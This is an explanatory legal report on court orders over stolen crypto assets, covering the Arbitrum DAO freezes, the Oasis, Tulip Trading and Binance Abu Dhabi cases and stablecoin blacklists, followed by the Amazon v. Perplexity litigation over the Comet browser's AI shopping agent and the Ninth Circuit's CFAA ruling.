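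Judge Margaret Garnett heard the dispute on May 6 and issued a two-page order on May 8, adopting a solution that Aave had suggested. The order let the DAO vote to send the ether to a wallet that Aave LLC controlled, and provided that the transfer "will not be deemed to be a violation of the Restraining Notice" (quoted in yyctrader, *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*). It also protected anyone who started the transaction, voted on it or took part in it. Once Aave LLC had the ether, the notice would bind the company as if the creditors had served it there, so Aave LLC could not spend, lend or move the ether without the court's permission.

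Garnett's order did not decide whether the ether belonged to North Korea, whether the creditors had to post a bond, or whether a restraining notice can bind a DAO. She could leave these questions open because the creditors' claim would move with the money to Aave LLC, which had already appeared in court and agreed to obey. If the company broke that promise, she could punish it.

The amended proposal changed who would receive the ether. The original plan would have sent it to a wallet that needed signatures from three of four organizations. L2BEAT, a research group that votes in the DAO, argued in *[Constitutional] AIP* that the court had not compelled the DAO to do anything and that token holders had chosen the most responsible course. The court did not require anyone to vote yes. But Aave Labs and colleagues wrote that the order "forces a modification" of their plan, and voters could safely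 approve only the transfer Garnett had described.

One delegate noticed that the code would send 0.05 ether less than the proposal stated and worried about explaining the difference to a judge. Another replied that the 0.05 ether, about $100, was for the transaction fee, which could only be paid with money already at the frozen address.

The Arbitrum Foundation's *[Constitutional] AIP* post advised the DAO to go ahead, and the binding vote opened. Under the DAO's timetable, the ether could not reach Aave LLC before about mid-June. On May 13, Garnett postponed the next hearing and asked for further written arguments, according to OneKey's *NY Judge Postpones Hearing on Aave’s Bid to Unlock $71M* (2026). Ownership of the ether appears to remain undecided. The recovery effort planned to borrow replacement funds so that Aave's users would not have to wait for the court.

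### Oasis: a court orders keyholders to act

Garnett permitted a transfer that token holders already wanted. The High Court in London went further in February 2023 by ordering the company behind Oasis, a service for borrowing against crypto, to help take money from a hacker.

The hacker had stolen 120,000 ether, worth about $320 million, from a bridge called Wormhole a year earlier. The trading firm Jump Crypto, which backed Wormhole, had covered the loss. In early 2023 the hacker deposited some of the proceeds as collateral for loans and signed up for an Oasis feature that adjusted the loans automatically. The feature required the hacker to give Oasis's contracts permission to manage the collateral. Oasis could change those contracts with an upgrade key that needed four of twelve signatures.

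On February 16, outside security researchers showed the Oasis team that the key could be used to reach the hacker's deposits. On February 21, the company received a court order to take all necessary steps to retrieve them. It briefly added a court-authorized third party to the keyholders, and the hacker's collateral was soon in that party's wallet. The recovery came to roughly $140 million after the hacker's loans were repaid. Oasis said it had kept the key only to protect users in an emergency and had not previously known it could be used this way.

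This is much closer to Rule 70's idea of appointing someone to act for an unwilling party, except that the appointee could get a valid signature. It worked because the key holders were willing to obey the court. The hacker got no warning because he could have used the time to withdraw the deposits. The secrecy also prevented him and Oasis's other users from questioning beforehand whether the court should use an emergency key this way.

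In the Oasis case, the judge acted before the money moved, so the order determined who would receive it. Arbitrum's council moved the ether before a court acted, without deciding who would ultimately receive it, which gave the creditors time to intervene.

### Tulip Trading: must developers write a patch?

In *Tulip Trading v. van der Laan*, a company owned by Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist who said he had invented Bitcoin, sued Wladimir van der Laan and other developers in the English courts. The company claimed that hackers had deleted its keys to about 111,000 bitcoin, worth some $4 billion in 2021. The developers had no power to move the coins, but the company argued that they owed it a duty to write a patch that would let it move them without the keys.

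A High Court judge found in March 2022 that the claim had no realistic chance of success. The Court of Appeal disagreed in February 2023 and said the question deserved a trial. Lord Justice Birss thought it arguable that the developers were a definable group who controlled changes to the software, and that bitcoin owners had in effect entrusted their property to them. If so, the developers might owe owners a fiduciary duty (a duty to act loyally in their interests), which might include writing the patch.

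The developers answered that they could not make anyone run the patch. Everyone who runs a Bitcoin computer chooses which software to install, so a disputed patch would at most split the network into two versions. The trial would have tested this, but in March 2024 the High Court found in a separate case that Wright had not invented Bitcoin and had forged documents on a large scale. Tulip then dropped its claim, so no English court has decided whether the duty exists.

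The developers' answer would be much weaker for Arbitrum, because a change to the Inbox takes effect once nine council members sign it, without anyone else installing anything. But the members could reasonably reply that token holders elected them to protect the network, and that a duty to recover every stolen coin would require them to decide who owned what.

### The October freeze

The council used the same method again after hackers robbed the crypto exchange Binance in October 2026. It acted at 8:08 a.m. Hong Kong time on October 30 (the evening of October 29 in New York). Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), drawing on the council's forum post, records that it took 8,425 ether and 74,559,805 ARB from one address, worth about $31 million at the prices Basis Desk quotes.

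Each transaction from an address has a serial number. According to the article, impersonating the thief had a useful side effect: the forced transfers used up the next numbers in line, which invalidated any transactions the thief had signed in advance with those numbers. Again the council moved everything to the 0DA0 address and restored the Inbox within the same Ethereum transaction.

Unlike ether, the stolen ARB carried votes. A constitutional proposal needs at least 150 million votes to be valid, and a thief who kept the tokens could have supplied almost half of them. The freeze protected the money and also kept the thief from using those votes.

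On November 5 Binance asked the DAO to return the funds. 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, sets out the terms. Three Binance companies would promise the Foundation, Offchain Labs and the council's members to cover any resulting losses without limit, and New York courts could enforce that promise. Binance would also halt the proposal if an injunction or other legal process restricted the transfer, unless a court directed otherwise. A restraining notice had arrived halfway through voting on April's Kelp proposal, and this clause at least gave the DAO a plan if that happened again.

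CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that the vote had 160.6 million ARB in favor by December 2, enough to pass the threshold. Voting was due to close on December 4, followed by a wait of at least 18 days, so the money could not move before December 22. A single transaction had made it impossible to sell the thief's tokens, but returning them to their apparent owner would take about seven weeks.

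### Does the power to freeze invite court orders?

A creditor has little reason to sue anyone but the thief if only the thief can move the stolen money. Arbitrum's council made the Kelp ether much easier to claim by putting it under the DAO's control. The New York notice depended on this, because it binds only people who owe the debtor money or hold the debtor's property.

Before the Kelp theft, the same creditors were already looking for assets that someone could freeze. In a February 2026 filing in the Kim case (reproduced in Docket Alarm, 2026), they asked which tokens Circle and Tether, two large stablecoin issuers, should have to hand over. The Defiant's *Lawyer Attempts to Seize Frozen ETH Linked to Kelp Exploit* reports that Gerstein's firm had earlier sought frozen USDT, Tether's token, from another theft attributed to North Korea, although the US government was already trying to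 return that money to the victims. Its source was Taylor Monahan, a security researcher who sits on Arbitrum's council and strongly dislikes the firm, but the February filing shows the same general approach.

People who cannot freeze funds can still end up in court. The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash's immutable pools, and Tulip sued developers who had no key to its bitcoin. *Binance's Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement* (Thompson, 2026) reports that after a theft from Binance, the exchange obtained orders from an Abu Dhabi court against stolen bitcoin that no company can freeze, and sent notice of them through Bitcoin transactions. *Abu Dhabi court* (CoinLab, 2026) reports that the same court told 18 firms to keep other stolen tokens frozen. To comply, those firms only had to leave the tokens where they were.

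The claim is therefore mostly right about orders that can be carried out, but not about lawsuits in general. It also matters whether someone has already used the power or only has it. Arbitrum's council existed for about three years before the Kelp theft, and the North Korea creditors came to the DAO only once it was holding funds they wanted.

A court could still order the council to freeze an address against its wishes. In 2016 Apple could object that the software the FBI wanted did not exist. The council has now written and used its code twice, so a judge might see another use as a routine request, closer to the telephone company's help in 1977. The members also could not easily claim that they were unable to comply. But a freeze needs nine signatures, and an American court could compel only members within its jurisdiction, so four members outside it could block the freeze by refusing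 to sign.

Giving up the power to freeze funds would remove this risk, but without that power the thieves would have kept about $100 million across the two thefts. One delegate suggested a standing policy for frozen assets instead. If the policy named a custodian in advance and set a deadline for claims, the DAO would not have to hold disputed money while its members worried about contempt, and creditors would still have someone to serve with court papers.

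## The Binance freezing order: unknown hackers, wallets and token issuers

In October 2026, Arbitrum's council froze $31 million, about half a percent of what the hackers had taken from Binance, but no council could move most of the rest. On November 18, Binance obtained an order against the unidentified hackers from a court in Abu Dhabi, and on December 1 it notified them by sending tiny payments to their Bitcoin addresses.

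*Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto* (Malinga, 2026) reports that the hackers emptied Binance wallets on ten blockchains on October 29. TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, called it the largest crypto theft on record. *Binance wins $6.5 billion asset-freezing order from Abu Dhabi court* (Varghese) reports that the theft apparently began when an engineer fell for a fake job offer. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a hacking group backed by the North Korean government. Binance covered its customers' losses of $6.3 billion and set out to recover the money itself.

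### What the court ordered

Nest Clearing and Custody, a Binance subsidiary, brought the case in the courts of the Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), a financial district with its own judges, according to the Taiwanese news report *幣安遭竊63億美元追查北韓駭客 首創發送比特幣微額交易送達法院禁令* (方, 2026). English common law applies directly there, so English decisions about stolen crypto apply too. HSF Kramer's *ADGM courts decide they have jurisdiction to issue worldwide freezing orders* describes a 2025 ruling that settled that the courts can freeze assets abroad.

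Justice William Stone granted a worldwide freezing order for up to $6.5 billion, proprietary injunctions and delivery-up orders, according to Halvorsen (2026) in *Binance wins $6.5B worldwide freeze served on the blockchain*. A freezing order stops defendants from disposing of their assets, stolen or not, before the court decides the claim. The $6.5 billion is a ceiling and doesn't mean that Binance has recovered anything. Proprietary injunctions protect particular property that the claimant says it still owns, and delivery-up orders require people to hand such property over.

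Courts usually issue a freezing order without warning the defendant, who can object afterwards, as with a temporary restraining order in the United States. In another case, a 2022 order of the ADGM Courts bound any respondent who had received it or had notice of it, and let the respondents apply to change or cancel it.

### Suing people nobody can name

English courts allow a claim against "persons unknown" if its description of them makes clear who is included and who is not. A judge applied this test in 2003, after someone had offered newspapers stolen copies of an unpublished Harry Potter novel. The publisher did not know who had the copies, but it could describe those people by what they had done.

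The UK Supreme Court limited claims against unknown people in 2019, when the victim of a hit-and-run accident tried to sue the unidentified driver. The claim could not go ahead because nobody had any way to tell the driver about it. Lord Sumption contrasted the driver with squatters in a known building, who can be notified by pinning the court papers to the door even if nobody knows their names. Sending a message to a hacker's wallet therefore helps to show that the hacker, like the squatters, can be told about the case.

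In 2017 an English court issued a worldwide freezing order against persons unknown, after hackers used a company's email to make its bank send them money. In 2020 Mr Justice Butcher heard *Ion Science v Persons Unknown*, a case about a crypto fraud by people who claimed to be connected to a firm called Neo Capital. The victims sought a freezing order against the fraudsters and customer records from Binance and another company.

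Later claimants divided the unknown people into categories. In 2021 a judge in another case involving Binance wanted the fraudsters, people who had received the assets without paying a proper price, and innocent recipients to be described separately. Otherwise, someone who had honestly bought a stolen token could have been in contempt without knowing it.

### Serving papers through a blockchain

A New York court was among the first to allow court papers to be served by token. Hackers stole nearly $8 million from LCX, an exchange in Liechtenstein, in January 2022, and LCX traced about $1.3 million in USDC to one Ethereum address. That June, Justice Andrea Masley allowed LCX's lawyers to send the address a token containing a link to the papers. The link recorded visits, so the lawyers could see whether anyone had opened it. Masley reasoned that the hackers had a reason to look at the address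 again because they had used it recently and still had money there.

The same month, Mr Justice Trower in London let Fabrizio D'Aloia, the victim of a fake trading site, serve papers by email and by sending a token to two wallets. In January 2023, another English judge allowed service by token alone.

Binance used the same idea on a much larger scale. Slashdot's *Binance Serves North Korean Hackers a Court Order* (2026) quotes a CoinDesk report that a single Bitcoin address sent payments to 23,444 addresses early on December 1. The payments carried a link to a notice in English, Korean and Chinese, presumably in the small data field that Glupteba's operators had used to publish their servers' addresses.

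A Bitcoin owner cannot refuse a payment but can easily ignore one. Fraudsters also send tiny payments with links, so sensible users don't click them. The court's notice isn't attached to the stolen money either. Bitcoin software treats each payment received as a separate amount, so the hackers can spend the stolen coins and leave the court's payment at the old address.

For this reason the list of addresses matters more than the payments. Halvorsen describes a "living" register of about 26,000 addresses. As the money moves, Binance's side updates the register and sends it to exchanges and token issuers. A new entry shows where the defendants' property seems to have gone. It does not add a defendant, because the order is against the thieves, not the addresses.

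This is a sensible way to follow money that can move between addresses in seconds, but it gives the claimant a lot of influence over who is suspected. An innocent person whose address appears by mistake can ask the court to correct the order, but would have to come forward and hire a lawyer. Tracing can also fail at trial. D'Aloia lost his claim against the exchange Bitkub in 2024 because his evidence did not show that his money had reached the wallet there.

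### What it means for the thieves and for other firms

North Korean hackers are very unlikely to obey a judge in Abu Dhabi. The court could find them in contempt, but it would have nobody to jail. The order is more likely to affect firms that the hackers need in order to spend the money. 方 argues that exchanges that accept the listed bitcoin can no longer plead ignorance, and that anyone who knowingly helps to move it may be in contempt.

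That claim is right about ignorance but probably too strong about contempt. A worldwide freezing order from an English court normally does not bind third parties abroad unless their local courts enforce it or they are already subject to the issuing court's authority. For an exchange outside Abu Dhabi, the bigger risk may be a lawsuit from Nest, since a buyer who knew about the theft cannot claim to have bought the coins in good faith.

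Some exchanges do not comply even with orders addressed to them. In *Wilden v Person Unknown* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), a German businessman had obtained a freezing order against a fraudster known only as "Smith" and a disclosure order against the exchange Huobi. Smith did not respond. Huobi replied by email that the victim should contact the police, and did not provide the information.

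#### The eighteen firms

The 18 firms that the Abu Dhabi court told to keep stolen tokens frozen include Circle and World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company. CoinLab reports that the firms are barred from lending or swapping the tokens or mixing them with other assets, and that the court made clear it was not accusing them of wrongdoing. Halvorsen says the practical reason for involving them is that some issuers and exchanges need a court order before they can return what they have frozen. Without one, a firm that gave the tokens to Binance might have to pay again if somebody else proved to be the owner.

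In *Piroozzadeh v Persons Unknown* (2023), a fraud victim had obtained an injunction against Binance without warning the exchange. Mr Justice Trower cancelled it as far as Binance was concerned. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, he criticized the victim for treating the exchanges like the alleged fraudsters. He agreed with Binance that the victim should have sought the injunction against the fraudsters and then given Binance notice of it.

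The 2026 order is easier to defend. In the earlier case, Binance had mixed its customers' deposits together, so it was hard to say that it still held the victim's tokens. In the 2026 case, the 18 firms have already isolated the tokens, but Binance cannot get them back through notice alone, because somebody has to transfer or reissue them.

Stone's court set a December 1 hearing to decide whether to continue the injunction against the firms and on what terms. 方's report the next day covers the Bitcoin payments but not a decision on returning assets. This part of the order does not cover Tether, which said it would work directly with Binance to reissue its tokens, in consultation with the authorities.

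#### How much is frozen

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $6.34 billion | Assets stolen on October 29 |
| $2.85 billion | Assets frozen or intercepted, about 45 percent of the total |
| $2.7 billion | The part of the frozen assets held in Tether's and Circle's tokens |
| $1.2 billion | The part of those tokens that US courts have let the Justice Department seize or restrain |
| $3.49 billion | Assets not frozen |

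Halvorsen reports the first two figures from Binance, and the last is the difference between them. Varghese gives the figures for the issuers and the Justice Department. CoinLab warns that the totals from Binance, the department and the companies may overlap, so adding them together could count some amounts twice. The American seizures could complicate Binance's claim, because the department and the Abu Dhabi court may both have authority over the same tokens.

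Tether and Circle froze their tokens shortly after the theft, about three weeks before Stone's order, so the order did not cause most of the freezing. It helps keep the tokens frozen and gives firms a legal basis for returning them.

### How an issuer freezes a token

A stablecoin such as USDC or USDT is a smart contract that records how many tokens each address holds. The issuer keeps a key that lets it add addresses to a blacklist. The contract rejects any transfer from a blacklisted address, so the tokens stay there but the owner cannot use them.

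Tether's contract on Ethereum has another command that destroys the tokens at a blacklisted address. Tether can then issue the same number to the victim, without needing the thief's key. Circle's original USDC contract had a blacklist but no such command, although Circle holds an upgrade key that it could use to add one.

#### The GENIUS Act

American law will soon require issuers to have this kind of control. The GENIUS Act, a federal stablecoin law passed in July 2025, allows a company to issue stablecoins in the United States only if it has the technology to obey lawful orders and will obey them. The act covers orders to seize, freeze or "burn" (destroy) tokens or to prevent their transfer. An order must identify the tokens or accounts with "reasonable particularity" and be open to review or appeal. American platforms may not offer a foreign issuer's stablecoin unless that issuer can and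 will obey such orders too. The act takes effect no later than January 18, 2027.

The Treasury proposed rules under the act in April 2026. The rules would require issuers to be able to block tokens even when the holder has never dealt with the issuer, as is usually the case with a thief.

Under the act, an issuer that made itself unable to obey orders, as Tornado Cash's developers did when they gave up their keys, would lose its right to issue the token.

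However, the definition covers only orders issued under federal law, so the Abu Dhabi order does not trigger the duty. Binance would probably have to persuade an American court to back it. The definition also requires a "final" order, so it is debatable whether it covers temporary restraining orders, which victims need most in the first hours after a theft. Issuers must still obey ordinary injunctions that bind them, even when the act does not apply.

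### Too slow or too quick

After hackers robbed the trading platform Drift in April 2026, critics led by ZachXBT, an anonymous blockchain investigator, accused Circle of doing nothing while the thieves used its transfer service to move about $230 million in USDC between blockchains over several hours. Circle replied that it freezes assets when the law requires it. Its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, argued that a private company should not decide such cases by its own judgment.

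Tether acts more readily on requests from police, but several people must approve a freeze, and their first step is visible on the blockchain before the freeze takes effect. The analytics firm AMLBot calculated in 2025 that suspects had moved about $78 million during these delays since 2017.

Other users complain that firms freeze too much. In March 2026 Circle froze 16 business wallets because of a sealed civil case in New York. ZachXBT argued that the businesses appeared unrelated to one another and that a basic check would have shown this. Circle later unfroze some of the wallets. CoinLab's *Binance freezes accounts under US court order, innocents hit* (2026) describes a similar complaint about a Colorado order linked to 27,304 addresses on the Tron blockchain. Binance and another exchange, OKX, froze accounts through December 17, including those of users who said they had nothing to do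 with the case.

Circle's reply is reasonable about who should decide, but it works badly if a court takes days to issue an order and a thief can move the tokens in minutes. The GENIUS Act does not fix this, because the issuer's duty begins only when there is an order. Letting issuers impose a short freeze at their discretion, which would lapse unless a court extended it, would probably address both complaints better than either company's present policy. Innocent owners would still need a quick way to object.

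Davis Polk's *Hong Kong court discharges proprietary injunction against cryptocurrency* describes a case in which the court lifted an injunction because Binance's earlier protective steps had made it unnecessary. The court still ordered Binance to disclose information that would help the victim trace his assets, on condition that he paid Binance's costs.

### Coins without an issuer

No company issues bitcoin or ether the way Circle issues USDC, so no company has a blacklist for them. Thieves therefore try to exchange stolen stablecoins for these assets as soon as they can. A forced transfer like the one on Arbitrum works only on a network where some group can change the rules.

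The Bitcoin wallets that Binance targeted held about 21,543 bitcoin, roughly $1.3 billion at early December prices. Thompson reports that 19 of them held 85 percent of it. Investigators can watch those wallets closely, and the hackers will have trouble selling that much bitcoin through exchanges that check the list. But they can wait, divide it among new addresses or sell it through brokers who do not ask where it came from. Unless the police obtain the private keys, neither Binance nor the court can move the coins.

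## Amazon v. Perplexity: an injunction against a shopping agent

In Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity AI, a San Francisco company, the court had a defendant that could carry out its order, unlike the Abu Dhabi court, which had no one it could order to move the stolen bitcoin. Perplexity could have kept its shopping agent off Amazon by changing its own servers, and in March 2026 a federal judge ordered it to keep the agent out of customers' accounts. The order never took effect, and in August the Ninth Circuit threw it out because it thought the customers, not Perplexity, were entering Amazon's computers.

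### How the Assistant shops

In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer, like Google Chrome. Comet includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. The Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026) describes how it works. When a user asks for a phone charger, for example, the Assistant takes a screenshot of the Amazon page in the browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions, such as what to type in the search box or which button to click, and the browser carries them out. If the user has logged in, the Assistant can use the addresses, payment cards and past orders in the account.

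To Amazon this looks like an ordinary visit, because the requests come from the customer's own computer and the login is valid. With each request, a browser also sends a line of text called a user-agent string, which normally names the browser and its version. Perplexity could have used the string to identify the agent, which would have let Amazon block it automatically, but it chose not to. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026), Amazon said that it could not distinguish Comet's activity from a person's. Even if Perplexity had labeled the agent, Amazon would have had to trust the label, since a browser's maker can put any text in the string.

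### What Amazon tried before suing

The dispute started before Comet existed. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon claims that in November 2024 an earlier Perplexity tool, "Buy with Pro", placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products into its store.

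Amazon detected Comet in its store in August 2025 and objected again. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives the complaint's account of what followed. Perplexity executive Dmitry Shevelenko told Amazon that Comet was not "agentic", although the company advertised it that way. On August 19 Amazon blocked Comet from customers' accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around the block. Amazon complained to Srinivas twice more in September. Perplexity disputes whether it knowingly altered the user-agent string after Amazon's block worked, and no court has decided the point.

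Amazon also relied on its terms of service, which require AI agents to identify themselves, and it sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter. In a published reply, Perplexity accused Amazon of "bullying" and of using legal threats to block innovation (Insurance Journal, 2025). It later argued that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). That motive is plausible, since an agent that goes straight to the requested item skips the sponsored ones, but Amazon could still be right that unlabeled software in its customers' accounts is a security problem.

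### The March 2026 injunction

Amazon sued in federal court in San Francisco on November 4, 2025, and asked for a preliminary injunction. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and on California's similar statute. The CFAA is mostly a criminal law, but it also lets the owner of a computer sue. Under the part Amazon used, a plaintiff must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or beyond what was authorized, and thereby obtained information from it. The computer must be "protected", a term that covers practically any machine connected to the internet, and the plaintiff must have lost at least $5,000 within a year.

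Judge Maxine Chesney thought the case was close but granted the injunction on March 9, 2026. She found "strong evidence" that Comet entered accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. The cost of the time Amazon's employees spent on tools to detect and block Comet easily exceeded the $5,000 threshold.

Her main authority was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision about a company that let people manage several social networks in one place. Power Ventures had its users' consent when it had promotional messages sent through their Facebook accounts. The court held that once Facebook sent the company a cease-and-desist letter, it also needed Facebook's permission. Amazon had sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter too.

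#### What Perplexity had to do

The order applied to Perplexity and to the people whom any injunction against a company binds, but not to Comet's users. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* lists the order's terms. Perplexity could not use AI agents to enter the protected parts of Amazon's systems, or use, create or take over Amazon accounts for that purpose. It had to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained this way and later certify that it had complied.

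Perplexity could have obeyed the ban more easily than almost anyone else in these cases. The Assistant depends on instructions from Perplexity's servers, so the company could have programmed the servers to send none for pages in logged-in Amazon accounts. That would have worked even for users who never updated their browsers. Adding a truthful user-agent string would not have been enough, because the order banned the agent's access even if it identified itself.

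If Perplexity had redesigned the Assistant to only highlight a button and let the user click it, it would have been harder to decide whether this still counted as using an agent to access an account. Apple and Epic are having a similar argument over the "spirit" of an injunction.

Deletion would have taken more work, because Perplexity would have had to find the Amazon pages among whatever screenshots and records it had kept. It could not have restored them if it won its appeal. Perplexity told the court that the injunction could also make it lose users and its early lead in AI-assisted shopping. Chesney still refused to make Amazon post a bond to cover such losses.

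She also refused to suspend the order for the whole appeal, but gave Perplexity seven days to ask the Ninth Circuit. The company appealed the next day. A panel of that court paused the order temporarily and then for longer, so the ban never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on March 17 that the ban would otherwise have started that day. So nobody knows how well the injunction would have worked, though there was little technical reason for it to fail.

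### Who "accesses" Amazon

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal in June and ruled on August 4, becoming the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Chesney and the parties in *Power Ventures* had concentrated on authorization, but the panel considered only the preceding requirement, whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all.

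Perplexity argued that it had not accessed Amazon's computers, because none of its own computers connected to them. The browser fetched pages from Amazon and showed them on the user's screen, and a screenshot went to Perplexity only after that. The company compared this to shopping on Amazon with Safari, Apple's browser. Safari can fill in the customer's address and card details at checkout, but nobody would accuse Apple of breaking into Amazon's computers.

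Amazon replied that Safari displays pages, whereas the Assistant acts on them. Perplexity had written that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper", and its servers controlled what the Assistant did. Amazon argued that Perplexity was responsible for the entry because it directed the Assistant.

Smith began with the text of the statute, which punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization. The word covers people and companies, and he considered the Assistant a tool, however advanced. But Amazon was suing Perplexity, not the Assistant, and a tool can belong to the user who gives it a task or to the company that controls it, so this step left open whose tool the Assistant was.

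To make that choice, he relied on *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court defined access as entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a file or folder. He concluded that the user enters Amazon with the Assistant's help, and that although Perplexity may receive screenshots and send instructions, "those activities, by themselves" are not entry.

Neither side's preferred precedent settled the matter. The court in *Power Ventures* had simply assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers. Perplexity's best case was *Meta Platforms v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 decision about a browser extension that recorded what its users saw on Facebook. The judge declined to treat the recording as access to Meta's computers, but those users did the browsing themselves, whereas the Assistant browses for its users.

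Smith therefore relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The rule also applies when such a statute is used in a civil case, because its words must mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. If Perplexity was breaking into Amazon's computers, Perplexity's users might be guilty of helping, and Smith doubted that Congress meant to criminalize shopping with a browser's assistant.

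#### The California statute

The panel dealt with Amazon's state claim in two paragraphs, which are probably the weakest part of the opinion. California's law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer "or causes" it to be accessed, and it defines access to include causing input to a computer. A company whose servers choose each click comes much closer to causing input than to entering a system. Smith acknowledged that the state definition might be broader, but held that the law still focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user.

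The result may still be right for another reason. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, cites *Oracle v. Rimini Street*, a 2018 Ninth Circuit decision about a firm that used automated tools to download Oracle's support files for Oracle's customers. Oracle's terms banned the method, but the customers were entitled to the files, and the court found no violation of the California law.

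### The other factors and the limits

To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that it is likely to suffer harm that money cannot repair, that the balance of hardship favors it, and that the order would serve the public interest. Chesney had inferred the harm largely from her finding of a likely violation, so her reasoning on harm failed when that finding did.

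Smith found Amazon's separate evidence of harm weak. Amazon's witnesses said the Assistant might not pick the best price, product or delivery method, but shoppers had chosen to use it, and it was unclear how many would blame Amazon. The security evidence was also limited. Perplexity said that Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the risks he described and that Perplexity had since fixed them. Only one of his examples involved a shopping site, and it was not Amazon. The panel added that a ban would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

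The panel repeatedly described its ruling as narrow. Smith wrote that the court was not creating a legal regime for AI agents and that its ruling was based only on the technology as described in the filings. He left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers itself, and whether it could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other ways, including under tort law. The panel noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access to its store through its terms of service.

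Kieran McCarthy, a lawyer who writes about web scraping, had called Chesney's ruling "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), he read the panel's opinion as agreeing with him. The panel was less harsh, since Smith conceded that there was almost no case law to guide a court and that the older cases fit poorly.

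### The arguments about sites and users

Amazon's best answer to the panel is that Perplexity makes choices a shopper would normally make. Someone shopping with Safari chooses every page and button, and autofill only copies details that person saved earlier. When a user asks the Assistant for toothpaste, Perplexity's servers select the page, the brand and the buttons to click, and the user may never see the product page. If a Perplexity employee sat at the user's keyboard and made those choices after Amazon had told the company to stay out, a court might well say that Perplexity had entered the account.

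Under *Power Ventures*, a helper acting with a user's permission has a weak legal position once the site's owner has refused it access. The user could reply that a helper does not become an intruder just because the store objects to it. The panel avoided the effect of *Power Ventures* without overruling it.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on August 18 to rehear the case. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026), Amazon argued that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which powerful agents may enter. Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026) reports that Amazon also said the panel had applied the wrong standard in reviewing Chesney's decision, and that the ruling would "occupy the field" in an area with few precedents. The court denied the request on September 10.

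Civil liberties groups had supported Perplexity, mainly because they worried about how the CFAA could be used against other people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation filed a brief with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and three other groups. Smith quoted the brief's technical account at length, including the statement that Perplexity's servers "never directly access Amazon's servers". The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University warned that Amazon's reading would chill public-interest journalism and research, according to the institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026). Reporters who study a platform often use automated tools that the platform would like to forbid. If ignoring a company's letter made that work hacking, the company could decide who was allowed to investigate it.

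This is a strong argument against using a criminal statute to enforce a store's preferences, but a much weaker one against letting Amazon enforce them at all, since a claim for breach of contract carries no risk of prison.

### Earlier fights over bots

Websites have used several legal theories to exclude automated visitors, and the theories that succeed have changed over time. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), Bidder's Edge collected listings from many auction sites so that people could search them together. Its software queried eBay about 100,000 times a day, and when eBay blocked its internet addresses, it sent the requests through other computers. A federal judge in California barred the company from copying eBay's listings with automated programs, on the theory that the queries were a trespass on eBay's servers. Three years later, the California Supreme Court limited that theory to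 cases where the intrusion harms the computers or interferes with their operation. An assistant that shops at roughly the pace of its user would rarely cause such harm or interference.

In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, by contrast, the injunction favored the company running the bots. The analytics firm hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might quit. LinkedIn sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter in 2017 and blocked its bots, and hiQ obtained an injunction requiring LinkedIn to restore their access. The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction in 2022, reasoning that the CFAA probably does not apply to pages that anyone can see without a password. That reasoning doesn't directly help an agent working inside a customer's password-protected account.

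LinkedIn eventually won on an ordinary contract claim. Later in 2022 the trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a permanent injunction and a $500,000 judgment.

In both cases the company that ran the bots sent the requests itself, so it was clear whom an order should name. Perplexity's software runs on its customers' computers, so the Ninth Circuit could treat the customers as the visitors.

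### Contract claims and blocking

Amazon took a similar path after the appeal, filing an amended complaint against Perplexity on September 21 that relies on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The court has not ruled on the accusation. It could matter a great deal if it concerns how the Assistant connects to Amazon, because the panel's decision depended on Perplexity's servers not contacting Amazon's directly.

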